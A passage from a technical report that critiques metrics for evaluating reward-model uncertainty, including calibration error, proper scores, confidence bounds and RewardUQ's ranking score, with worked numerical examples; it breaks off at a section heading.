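Improving the curves requires changing some confidences relative to others. JUCAL does this for a group of classifiers by fitting two constants: one scales each classifier's own confidence, and the other scales how much the classifiers disagree. On one text-classification dataset, temperature scaling lowered the log loss of a group of five from 0.547 to 0.543 and left the average error rate over all coverages at 0.109. JUCAL lowered the log loss to 0.497 and the average error rate to 0.076.

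Being blind to scale is harmless if a developer only needs an order. As Park and colleagues point out, picking the best of several reasoning attempts needs nothing more. But they also want to decide how many attempts to generate, and for that the size of the probability matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching at least one success with probability 99% takes

log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

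attempts, rounded up. That is 7 attempts at p = 50% and 21 at p = 20%. A model that gives 50% when the truth is 20% would stop after 7 attempts and succeed only 79% of the time (the numbers are the author's). Park and colleagues found that process reward models tend to err in this direction, especially on hard problems.

### The case for a single proper score

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging a finished system. Papers that report ECE usually add accuracy or ROC area to cover what it misses, but using two separate measures gives readers no way to choose between a system with lower calibration error and one that makes fewer mistakes. (*RewardUQ* also uses two measures, an ECE limit and a ranking score.) A proper score combines both in one number, and Ferrer and Ramos would pick the system with the lower score even if it is miscalibrated.

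Proper scores are justified because they measure the loss from acting on predictions, averaged over many kinds of decision. Suppose someone acts whenever the predicted probability of an event exceeds a threshold t, where acting needlessly incurs a loss of t and failing to act when needed incurs a loss of 1 − t. Then t is the best threshold for anyone who knows the true probability. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) sets out the classical result that adding up these losses over all thresholds, with some choice of weights, produces a proper score. Equal weights give half the Brier score. Weights of 1/(t(1 − t)), which are largest near 0 and 1, give log loss.

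The weights are also a weakness of this approach, because different weights can reverse a ranking. Inflated C ties with predictor B on the Brier score, at 0.160, but is clearly worse on log loss. If its rewards were 2.5 times too large instead of 2.9, it would beat B on the Brier score (0.154 against 0.160) but still lose on log loss (0.552 against 0.500). Ferrer and Ramos show a similar disagreement in a simulation with 100,000 cases. An overconfident classifier beat a perfectly calibrated one that had a harder task on the Brier score, but the two tied on log loss.

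They recommend log loss by default, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, because the Brier score penalizes bad predictions near 0% and 100% too lightly. However, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that outliers and wrong labels can make log loss unstable. One pair with its label accidentally reversed would add 8.5 to inflated C's total log loss, but at most 1 to its total Brier score. Unexpected labels are common in preference data, so it matters whether they are clerical errors or real opinions. If a few percent of annotators really do prefer the other response, a confidence of 99.98% is wrong and should be penalized heavily.

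To avoid choosing weights, *U-Calibration* (2023) takes a forecaster's worst regret over all bounded proper scores. Regret here means the score lost compared with the best single probability the forecaster could have given every time. On a symmetrised test set that probability is 50%, so predictor A has no regret, and the measure can't replace a test of discrimination.

### What one number hides

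The main objection to a single proper score is that it doesn't show what is wrong with a model. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) argues that complex models can reach a low loss through high accuracy alone, which makes the loss a poor measure of calibration. The 2025 review also lists mixing calibration with accuracy as a drawback of both the Brier score and log loss.

Predictor B and inflated C both have a Brier score of 0.160, but they need different treatment. Dividing inflated C's rewards by 2.9 recovers C, which has a Brier score of 0.1375. Predictor B is already calibrated, so rescaling can only make it worse, and improving it would take better training or better data. A developer who saw only the two Brier scores would have no reason to prefer either predictor.

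One option is to report a proper score together with its calibration and refinement terms. Popordanoska, Gruber and Tiulpin (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, developed estimators of these terms that work for any proper score and whose bias disappears as the test set grows. Chidambaram and Ge also recommend reporting calibration error with the score, and add that the two should match, so that a paper using the Brier score reports squared calibration error.

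Ferrer and Ramos prefer a simpler calculation, which they call calibration loss. The evaluator fits a recalibration method such as temperature scaling on held-out data and subtracts the score after recalibration from the score before it. For inflated C, log loss falls from 0.605 to 0.423, so 30% of the original loss was due to miscalibration. If the recalibration method is too crude to remove all the miscalibration, what remains is counted as poor discrimination. Ferrer and Ramos accept this because the result still measures how much the developer would gain by adding that recalibration step. They regard calibration loss as a tool for fixing a system during development, not for judging it afterwards.

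### Comparing models after recalibration

The other approach is to recalibrate every model, then rank them by proper score. Predictor C and its inflated copy then tie at 0.1375, ahead of predictor B at 0.16. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues prove that a model's refinement term is the lowest loss achievable by adjusting its outputs, and its calibration error is the amount by which the best adjustment reduces the loss. In practice, they use temperature scaling as the adjustment.

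They use this to decide when to stop training. In one run on small photographs, an image classifier's calibration error and refinement error were lowest at different times, so stopping when the total loss was lowest minimized neither. They recommend stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, and then applying the temperature. This gave a lower final loss across several kinds of model and data. The same rule would suit a developer choosing between saved versions of a reward model, because the version that discriminates best may be overconfident.

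Recalibrating a reward model before scoring it is fair only if the user will recalibrate it too. For someone who downloads the model and uses its probabilities unchanged, the relevant score is the one before recalibration, which includes all of the miscalibration. The correction must also suit the data on which the model will be used. Ferrer and Ramos note that calibration seems to suffer more than discrimination when the data changes. A temperature fitted on UltraFeedback could therefore be wrong for RewardBench even if the model's confidence ranks its predictions equally well on both.

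## Confidence bounds on preferences and their calibration

ECE and proper scores evaluate single probabilities, but a prediction of 50% could reflect either divided opinion or a lack of data. A model that also gives a range can distinguish the two, because a range of 48–52% suggests divided opinion and 10–90% suggests a lack of data.

Developers can use such ranges to decide what to annotate. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generate many responses to each prompt and pick two for a large language model judge to compare. One rule they test picks the two responses whose preference probability has the widest range. Another, DeltaUCB, picks the two with the highest upper bound on that probability, where one response may be much better than the other. Their system did about as well as or better than fixed selection rules with as little as one-sixth of the annotations.

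### From rewards to a range

The models in *RewardUQ* give each response a reward r and an estimate u of the uncertainty in that reward. A positive factor β (beta) sets how far the interval extends on each side:

lower reward = r − β × u

upper reward = r + β × u

The bounds on the preference probability come from the smallest and largest gaps that these intervals allow:

lower bound = σ(lower reward of A − upper reward of B)

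upper bound = σ(upper reward of A − lower reward of B)

Suppose response A has a reward of 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.4, and response B has a reward of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.3. (This and the other numerical examples in this section are this report's own.) With β = 2, A's interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8 and B's from 0.4 to 1.6. The difference, A minus B, ranges from −0.4 to 2.4, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is 73%, with a range of 40–92%.

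The gap's range is 1.0 ± 2 × (0.4 + 0.3). Adding the two uncertainties assumes the worst case, in which A's reward is at its lowest when B's is at its highest. If the two errors were independent, the gap's uncertainty would be √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the range for the preference probability would narrow to 50–88%.

The worst-case assumption can make the range far too wide in an ensemble, where u is the standard deviation of the members' rewards. Suppose three members give A and B rewards of 2 and 1, 5 and 4, and −1 and −2. All three give A the same 73% chance of being preferred. But each response's rewards have a standard deviation of 3, so with β = 2 the range runs from almost 0% to almost 100%. This happens because preference data doesn't determine the additive constant in each member's rewards. *RewardUQ* limits the problem with a training penalty that keeps each member's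 rewards close to zero. Another option is to measure how much the gap between A's and B's rewards varies across members, which is zero here.

### What counts as a confident prediction

*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses, A and B, do not overlap. Equivalently, the whole range for the probability that A is preferred must lie on one side of 50%. The lower bound of this range is above 50% exactly when A's lower reward is greater than B's upper reward, so A's entire interval is above B's. Likewise, the upper bound is below 50% exactly when B's entire interval is above A's. If the intervals touch at one point, one probability bound is exactly 50% and the prediction is unconfident.

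In the example the intervals share the stretch from 1.2 to 1.6, so the prediction is unconfident. In terms of the gap, a prediction is confident when

|r(A) − r(B)| > β × (u(A) + u(B))

A prediction can be "confident" in this sense without giving the favoured response a high probability. At β = 2, a gap of 0.04 with a total uncertainty of 0.01 gives a prediction of 51% and a range of 50.5% to 51.5%. This prediction is confident, although people are almost evenly split. A gap of 3.0 with a total uncertainty of 2.0 gives a prediction of 95%, but this prediction is unconfident because its range is 27% to 99.9%.

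### Measuring whether the bounds hold

A lower bound should not exceed the frequency that follows, and an upper bound should not fall short of it. *RewardUQ* measures violations with an expected lower calibration error (ELCE) and an expected upper calibration error (EUCE):

ELCE = average of max(lower bound − observed frequency, 0)

EUCE = average of max(observed frequency − upper bound, 0)

As with ECE, the evaluator groups entries into bins to measure observed frequencies, but does so twice, once by lower bound and once by upper bound. In each bin, the evaluator compares the average bound with the observed frequency, which is the share of entries where the first-listed response wins. A bin adds to the error only if this frequency is below the average lower bound or above the average upper bound.

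Suppose a model puts the probability that A wins at 70–90% for each of 100 pairs, and A wins 65 of them. The symmetrised test set also contains the 100 flipped copies.

| Entries | Range | First-listed response wins | Lower bound too high by | Upper bound too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original | 70–90% | 65% | 5 points | 0 |
| 100 flipped | 10–30% | 35% | 0 | 5 points |

ELCE and EUCE are both 2.5 points. They are always equal on a symmetrised set with mirrored bins, because flipping a pair turns a lower bound of 70% into an upper bound of 30% and a frequency of 65% into one of 35%. Every violation of a lower bound therefore comes with an equal violation of an upper bound. *RewardUQ* reports the common value as the expected bound calibration error (EBCE).

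The frequency in the example lies 5 points outside the range, but EBCE is 2.5 points because half of the lower bounds hold. EBCE is likewise half of ECE if the range shrinks to the prediction itself, because ELCE then measures the overestimates and EUCE the underestimates, and the two add up to ECE. An EBCE of 0.01 is therefore a less strict standard than an ECE of 0.01.

### The range from 0% to 100%

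A model that gives every pair a range of 0–100% has an EBCE of zero, since no frequency can fall outside it. A developer can also bring the EBCE of any other model as close to zero as they like by raising β, provided its uncertainty estimates are all above zero. Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that always predicting 0–100% also satisfies a related criterion, which requires the number of events to lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones.

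On a finite test set, EBCE favours the useless range of 0–100%, which scores exactly zero. A perfectly calibrated predictor with zero-width ranges has an average ECE of 0.022 by chance on 1,000 pairs with ten bins, so its EBCE averages 0.011, slightly above the limit of 0.01 that *RewardUQ* sets.

EBCE should therefore be paired with a measure that rewards narrow ranges. For the same reason, research on credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, measures both coverage and efficiency. With two outcomes, a credal set is a range of probabilities. Coverage is the share of cases whose true distribution lies in the set, and efficiency is higher for smaller sets. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) defines efficiency as one minus the average width, which gives 0.48 for the range 40–92% and zero for 0–100%.

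*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) found that higher coverage often came with lower efficiency on both image and language data. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) acknowledges that two models may not be comparable, because one can have better coverage and the other better efficiency.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that no useful proper score exists for sets of probabilities, as the Brier score does for single probabilities. If a score always makes reporting one's true set at least as good as reporting any other, it must give every report the same score. A precise forecast then scores no better than a forecast of 0–100%.

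Narrow bounds can also be uninformative, even when they are calibrated. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) calls a method sharply calibrated if it is calibrated and no other calibrated method gives strictly narrower sets. A predictor that always reports 50% with no uncertainty has an EBCE of zero and perfect efficiency, yet it never favours a response. The ranking score in *RewardUQ* gives credit only for confident correct predictions, so predictors that always report 0–100% or 50–50% get none. However, the width of a range affects this score only by determining whether the range excludes 50%, so 51–99% counts the same as 74–76%.

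### Bounds that hold only on average

Suppose a model gives A a range of 60–90% on 1,000 pairs. Half are coding questions, where A wins 45% of the time, and half are casual conversations, where A wins 85%. A wins 65% overall, which is within the range, so EBCE is zero. But on the coding questions the lower bound is 15 points too high, and the model confidently favors A even though A loses most of those comparisons.

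In ECE, only an error in the opposite direction can cancel an error, but in EBCE, a correct range can also do so if its true frequency is far enough inside its bounds. Suppose half the ranges in a bin are 60–65% with a true frequency of 55%, and the other half are 60–99% with a true frequency of 90%. The wide ranges are correct, but they raise the bin's average frequency to 72.5%, which hides the violation in the narrow ones. An evaluator can look for such failures by computing EBCE separately for each category of prompt, although the results will be noisier.

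A stricter requirement, validity, is that the range contains the true probability for every case. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, point out that one label per case is not enough to test this directly, so they test a necessary condition. For an ensemble, they look for a calibrated weighted average of the members' predictions, with weights that may change from case to case. If no such average exists, the ranges cannot all be valid. In simulations with two classifiers and 400 test cases, the test detected true probabilities just outside the range every time with three of the four calibration measures they tried.

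Passing the test proves much less than failing it. In the example, predicting 65% for every pair is calibrated and falls within the 60–90% range, but 65% is wrong for both kinds of question.

Several labels per case allow a more direct check. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use images labelled by many people to check whether each image's vote distribution lies in the predicted set. The same check on preference pairs would need many votes per pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer one option and the predicted range is 50–70%, which is correct. With four votes per pair, as in MultiPref, the observed share falls inside that range only 35% of the time.

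Even two votes per pair help if the evaluator pools the pairs. In the example with coding questions and conversations, two random annotators would agree on 62.5% of pairs, but on only 54.5% if the true share were 65% on every pair. The higher agreement means that one range covers pairs with quite different shares. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) uses such data to separate disagreement from ignorance with guarantees, and states that the method requires several independent labels for each case.

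When no case repeats, no amount of single-vote training data can guarantee narrow ranges for preference probabilities without further assumptions. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) considers ranges that contain a new case's true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. If no case repeats and people split 70 to 30 on every pair, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 83 percentage points, however large the dataset. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that such ranges can shrink when there are few enough distinct cases for the amount of data. Natural-language prompts and responses rarely repeat, so narrow ranges for preferences depend on assumptions, such as that similar responses have similar rewards.

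### What β changes

*RewardUQ* sets β to 2 for an ensemble of small output networks and for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one model. It sets β to 0.5 for a Bayesian linear output layer. If u were the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, an interval with β = 2 would contain the true reward 95% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 would contain it 38% of the time.

These percentages don't carry over to the actual models. An ensemble's spread measures only how much its members disagree, and they can all be wrong in the same way. For the Bayesian layer, *RewardUQ* saves computation by omitting weights, none larger than 1/4, from the formula for how much information the training pairs provide. Where the data outweighs the prior, this makes u at most half the value the full formula would give. A β of 0.5 then corresponds to a quarter of a standard deviation or less.

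The table shows how the choice between 0.5 and 2 affects four pairs.

| Reward gap | Total uncertainty | Prediction | Range at β = 0.5 | Range at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 55% | 45–65% | 20–86% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 57% | 56–59% | 52–62% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 73% | 66–79% | 40–92% |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 88% | 77–94% | 23–99% |

Three predictions are confident at β = 0.5, but only the 57% prediction is still confident at β = 2. Each pair stops being confident at the β equal to its gap divided by its total uncertainty, which is 1.43 for the 73% prediction. Changing β doesn't change the probabilities, so win rate, ECE and log loss stay the same and can't be used to choose β.

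Conversely, temperature scaling changes the probabilities. If the uncertainties are divided by the same temperature, the same predictions stay confident, because the gap and the total uncertainty scale by the same factor.

If two methods use different values of β, one may make more confident predictions because of its β more than because of the quality of its uncertainty estimates. A fairer comparison would vary β for each method, plot EBCE against the average width of the ranges, and compare the widths at equal EBCE. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* similarly plots coverage against efficiency for methods with an adjustable setting.

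Changing β scales every interval by the same factor, so it cannot correct a model whose uncertainty is low on unfamiliar responses and high on familiar ones. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) states that the variance is useful for penalising uncertain rewards during training only if it tracks the model's epistemic uncertainty.

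## A ranking score for confident right and wrong predictions

Even calibrated bounds can be useless, so a developer also wants confident predictions, those whose two reward intervals do not overlap, to be right more often than the others. *RewardUQ* measures this by sorting the test pairs into four groups and combining the counts into a ranking score.

### The four counts

| | Confident | Unconfident |
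|---|---|---|
| The model favours the response people preferred | Confident true (CT) | Unconfident true (UT) |
| The model favours the other response | Confident false (CF) | Unconfident false (UF) |

Let T be the number of right predictions (CT + UT) and F the number of wrong ones (CF + UF). The win rate is T / n, where n is the number of pairs. One of *RewardUQ*'s examples has 110 pairs, with CT = 40, UT = 60, CF = 2 and UF = 8, so T = 100, F = 10 and the win rate is 91%.

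Earlier research on image classifiers used these groups. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, call a prediction certain if its uncertainty is below a threshold. They compute the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, (CT + UF)/n, which is 0.44 in the example. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) uses the same measure and advises checking how it changes with the threshold. In *RewardUQ*, the factor β, which sets the width of the intervals, serves as the threshold.

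### The formula

The ranking score gives credit for confident right predictions and subtracts a penalty for confident wrong ones:

RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

The parameter α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and changes the denominator of each count. With α = 0.2, the value *RewardUQ* uses, the denominators in the example are 100 + 2 = 102 and 10 + 20 = 30, so the score is 40/102 − 2/30 = 0.33. Each confident right prediction adds 1/102 and each confident wrong one subtracts 1/30, so one confident mistake cancels 3.4 confident successes. Unconfident predictions affect only the denominators, and a model that is never confident scores zero at every α.

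At α = 0 the formula becomes CT/T − CF/F, the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. The example gives 40% − 20% = 0.20. *RewardUQ* calls this version conceptually related to Youden's index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. The index is their sum minus 1. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) cites a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8% for one cut-off of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which gives an index of only 0.14. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity to 83.4% but reduces specificity to 38.9%, for an index of 0.22.

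The ranking score equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 if a right prediction stands for an ill person and a confident prediction for a positive test result. Sensitivity is then CT/T and specificity is UF/F, which gives CT/T + UF/F − 1 = CT/T − CF/F. *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2020) defined the shares CT/T and UF/F for neural networks that classify chest X-rays, but reported them separately.

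At α = 1 both denominators equal n, and the score is (CT − CF)/n. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use a score of the same form in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual questions for language models. They subtract the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones and divide by the number of questions, so declining to answer counts as zero. They note that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36.

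### Differences that leave the score unchanged

*RewardUQ* uses small examples to show what each extreme misses. The table combines these examples and adds the scores that the paper does not list (author's calculations).

| Model | CT | UT | CF | UF | Win rate | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 42 | 63 | 1 | 4 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
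| 3 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 44% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 48 | 52 | 10 | 0 | 91% | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

At α = 0, models 1, 2 and 3 tie. Model 2 makes half as many mistakes as model 1, but both models are confident in 40% of their right predictions and 20% of their wrong ones. Model 3's confidence rate is 30 percentage points higher than model 1's for both right and wrong predictions, so the two increases cancel in the subtraction.

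The index ignores how common the disease is, which is an advantage for a medical test. Silveira and colleagues point out that researchers can recruit any number of ill and healthy people without changing sensitivity or specificity, and a disease's prevalence is not a measure of the test's quality. Ignoring the win rate is a drawback for a reward model, because the win rate is the main thing a developer wants to know about the model.

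At α = 1, models 1, 4 and 5 tie, because each has 38 more confident right predictions than confident wrong ones. Model 4 ranks the wrong response higher in most pairs, and model 5 is confident in all ten of its mistakes.

With α = 0.2, all five scores differ, but other models can still tie. If model 1 became confident in 17 more of its right predictions and 5 more of its wrong ones, its score would still be 0.33, since 17/102 equals 5/30 (author's example). No choice of α can avoid such ties. *RewardUQ* explains that three of the four counts can vary freely once the number of pairs is fixed, so many combinations must get the same score.

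These comparisons are also noisy, mainly because good models make few mistakes. Model 1's score at α = 0 has a standard error of about 0.14, most of which comes from its ten wrong predictions. Its score of 0.20 would not be significantly above zero by the test that Silveira and colleagues recommend for medical diagnosis. The standard error is typically about 0.03 on 1,000 pairs with a win rate of 80% (author's calculations). Comparing two reward models on the same pairs also requires a paired analysis, as does comparing two medical tests on the same patients.

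### When it pays to be confident

Suppose a model has a win rate of a on a large test set, and in one pair the response it favours has a chance q of being the one people preferred. If the model's intervals narrow until this prediction counts as confident, T and F stay the same, and the expected score changes by 1/n times

q / (a + α(1 − a)) − (1 − q) / ((1 − a) + αa)

The first part is the expected credit and the second the expected penalty. The two denominators add up to 1 + α, so the change is positive when

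q > (a + α(1 − a)) / (1 + α)

This is the author's derivation. The table gives the chance of being right above which confidence raises the score.

| Win rate | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 57% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 77% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 50% |

At α = 1, the threshold for a confident prediction is always a 50% chance of being right. A model that picks the likelier response meets it on every pair, so the best strategy is to shrink all the intervals to zero width. The score then equals 2 × win rate − 1, as *RewardUQ* notes, and contains no information about uncertainty. The same rule works better in AA-Omniscience, whose questions are so hard that the most accurate models at its launch answered only 39% correctly. Many of a model's answers there have less than a 50% chance of being right, so declining to give them improves its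 score.

At α = 0, confidence raises the expected score only on pairs where the model's chance of being right exceeds its win rate. At α = 0.2, the threshold is two-thirds of the way from 50% to the win rate, so a more accurate model has a higher threshold. For example, if the favoured response has a 75% chance of being the preferred one, confidence at this α helps a model with a win rate of 80% and hurts one with a win rate of 90%. The threshold for the same pair also rises when the same model is evaluated on an easier test set.

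Predictor C illustrates how the choice of α changes the best strategy. It is calibrated and is right on 95% of one half of its pairs and 65% of the other, so its win rate is 80%.

| Pairs on which C is confident | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 95% half | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| All | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the two halves were separate categories of prompts, the order of averaging and scoring would also matter. On RewardBench, *RewardUQ* first averages the rates over four categories and then computes the ranking score from those averages. With two equal categories and confidence only in the easy one, this method gives C a score of 0.50 at α = 0.2. Scoring each category separately and averaging the results would give 0.39 (author's calculation). The first method raises a model's score for being more confident in an easier category, even if its confidence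 doesn't indicate which answers within a category are doubtful.

Medical statisticians have criticised Youden's index because the relative weight it gives to false positives and false negatives depends on how common the illness is. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves that the index weights the two errors equally, as Youden wrote that it did, only when exactly half the people tested are ill. When 75% are ill, choosing a cut-off by the index means counting one wrongly diagnosed healthy person as three times as bad as one missed patient. When 25% are ill, the ratio is reversed. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women merely because the disease is more common in men.

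In the ranking score with α = 0.2, one confident mistake cancels 2.3 confident successes for a model with a win rate of 80% and 4 for a model with a win rate of 95%. The score therefore applies different penalties to the models it compares.

Benchmarks for language models avoid this by fixing the penalty in advance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and giving 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake, so that answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, using a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. It repeats the ranking with penalties from 1 to 9, and the same system comes first every time.

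A developer could score reward models in the same way, with (CT − k × CF)/n and one k for all of them. If using a wrong preference label does three times as much harm as using a right one does good, k is 3, and a model scores above zero only if more than 75% of its confident predictions are right.

### Multiplying the rewards

The ranking score does not measure whether the probabilities are calibrated. Multiplying every reward and interval limit by the same positive number changes the probabilities, but not which response has the higher reward or which predictions are confident. All four counts therefore stay the same, and so does the score at any α.

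Suppose a model gives response A a reward of 2.0 with an interval of 1.6 to 2.4, and response B a reward of 1.0 with an interval of 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows how the probability that people prefer A changes (author's calculation).

| Rewards and intervals multiplied by | Predicted probability | Range | Confident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 51–54% | Yes |
| 1 | 73% | 60–83% | Yes |
| 3 | 95% | 77–99% | Yes |

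If people prefer the favoured response in 73% of such pairs, only the middle row is calibrated. The probabilities in the other two rows are off by more than 20 percentage points, one too low and one too high, but all three rows have the same ranking score.

The score also stays the same when all the rewards and interval limits undergo any transformation that preserves their order, such as cubing, because the counts depend only on which of two numbers is higher. Changing only the intervals, for instance by raising β, changes the score. The score therefore depends on how wide the intervals are relative to the reward gaps, but not on the probability implied by a gap of a given size.

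### The choice of 0.2

*RewardUQ* sets α between 0 and 1 because each extreme has a flaw. At α = 0, the score cannot distinguish models with very different win rates, and at α = 1, a model with no uncertainty estimates is scored on its win rate alone. The paper says that 0.2 balances confidence and accuracy well, and its project page calls it a "balanced choice". Neither gives a reason for preferring 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.5.

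With α = 0.2, a higher win rate raises the score if the two shares from the α = 0 version stay fixed. The paper shows this by rewriting the score in terms of those shares, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the win rate. When the win rate rises from 60% to 80%, the weight on the confident share of right predictions rises from 0.88 to 0.95, and the weight on the confident share of wrong predictions falls from 0.77 to 0.56. For a model that is confident in 40% of its right predictions and 20% of its wrong ones, the score would rise from 0.20 to 0.27.

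But improving a model usually also changes the shares. Raising predictor C's accuracy on its harder half from 65% to 85% raises its win rate from 80% to 90%. If both versions are confident only on the easier half, the improvement lowers the ranking score at α = 0.2 from 0.50 to 0.43. The new successes are unconfident, so they earn no credit, but they increase the credit's denominator and reduce the penalty's denominator. For any α below 1, turning an unconfident mistake into an unconfident success lowers the score of a model that is confident on at least one pair (author's derivation).

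This is why model 4 in the earlier table has the highest score of the five at α = 0.2, even though it picks the preferred response less often than a coin toss would. It also lets a developer inflate the score. *RewardUQ* counts ties as mistakes, so if a developer set the two rewards equal in every pair where model 1 is unconfident, all 68 predictions would become unconfident mistakes. The win rate would drop from 91% to 36%, and the ranking score would rise from 0.33 to 0.72. Anyone who uses the score should therefore also check the win rate.

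The second flaw also remains in part. A model that is confident about everything scores 0.40 at a win rate of 80% and 0.50 at 85%. Predictor C also scores 0.50 when it is confident only on its easier half, so 5 more points of win rate raise the score as much as C's ability to tell its reliable answers from its doubtful ones.

The three versions can be tried on real language models, though with data on trivia questions instead of preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. If "yes" counts as confident, all four rates can be calculated from the published percentages. The scores are this report's own calculations.

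| Model | Correct answers | Said "yes" | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 0.2 if always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 93% | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is clearly first at α = 0 and Gemini 3 Flash is last. Their order switches at an α of about 0.17, so the winner depends on whether α is set to 0.15 or 0.2. Gemini also ranks last of the three on a measure from psychology that Park, Meyerson and colleagues use, which corrects for a general tendency to say "yes".

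The last column illustrates the break-even rule. Claude said "no" to 18% of the questions and was right on 82% of those, which is above its break-even rate of 79% at α = 0.2, so it would have scored higher by saying "yes" to every question. For Gemini, replacing all its self-assessments with "yes" would have changed the score by only 0.003. At this setting, the ranking between the two mostly reflects their accuracy and how often they said "yes".

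In this score, α trades off accuracy against the ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones. *RewardUQ* instead describes "specific trade-offs between calibration and discrimination", and acknowledges that these may not reflect every aspect of a model's practical usefulness. The mention of calibration is inaccurate, since rescaling can ruin a model's calibration without changing its score.

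The second part understates the problem. Intervals in *RewardUQ* represent a lack of knowledge, but the score depends on whether single predictions turn out right, which also depends on how much people disagree. If a model has learned exactly how people divide on every pair, its intervals should have no width, so every prediction is confident unless people split exactly evenly. This model scores zero at α = 0. At α = 0.2 and a win rate of 80%, it scores 0.40, which is less than predictor C would get by reporting wide intervals on its harder half, even though C has nothing left to learn there (author's calculation).

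*RewardUQ* justifies the score as a way to find reliable training data and to choose which pairs to label next. The score suits the first use, because a developer who keeps only the confident predictions needs them to be right, and it doesn't matter why the others are uncertain. For the second use, the score can favour the wrong model, because it rewards wide intervals on pairs that divide people almost evenly, even when the model already predicts those pairs precisely and would learn little from more labels.

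## Ways to combine calibration error with a ranking score

A developer choosing between reward models needs a rule that uses both the ranking score and calibration error, because the ranking score does not depend on the scale of a model's probabilities and calibration error does not show whether the model gives its reliable predictions higher confidence than its doubtful ones. The two kinds of measure often agree, and the choice of rule matters when they do not. Thies and colleagues found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate on RewardBench 2, but the correlation was imperfect and was weakest for maths and for instructions with precise constraints.

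### RewardUQ's limits on calibration error

*RewardUQ* uses its rule to choose training settings for each method and base language model:

1. Train a reward model with every combination of settings on a fixed grid. The grid has 27 combinations for an ensemble of small output networks and 9 for a Bayesian linear output layer.
2. Measure each model's ECE and EBCE on about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback.
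3. Discard every model with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01.
4. Choose the remaining model with the highest ranking score at α = 0.2.

The study then compares the chosen models' ranking scores on RewardBench and reports their calibration separately, without applying the limits again.

Calibration affects the choice only through the two limits. A model with an ECE of 0.049 and a ranking score of 0.50 beats one with an ECE of 0.001 and a ranking score of 0.49. The rule rejects a model with an ECE of 0.051, however high its ranking score. The paper says that the limits "ensure reasonable calibration", but it does not explain the choice of 0.05 and 0.01. If no setting meets the limits, the rule selects nothing and the developer needs a fallback.

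### Three predictors and five rules

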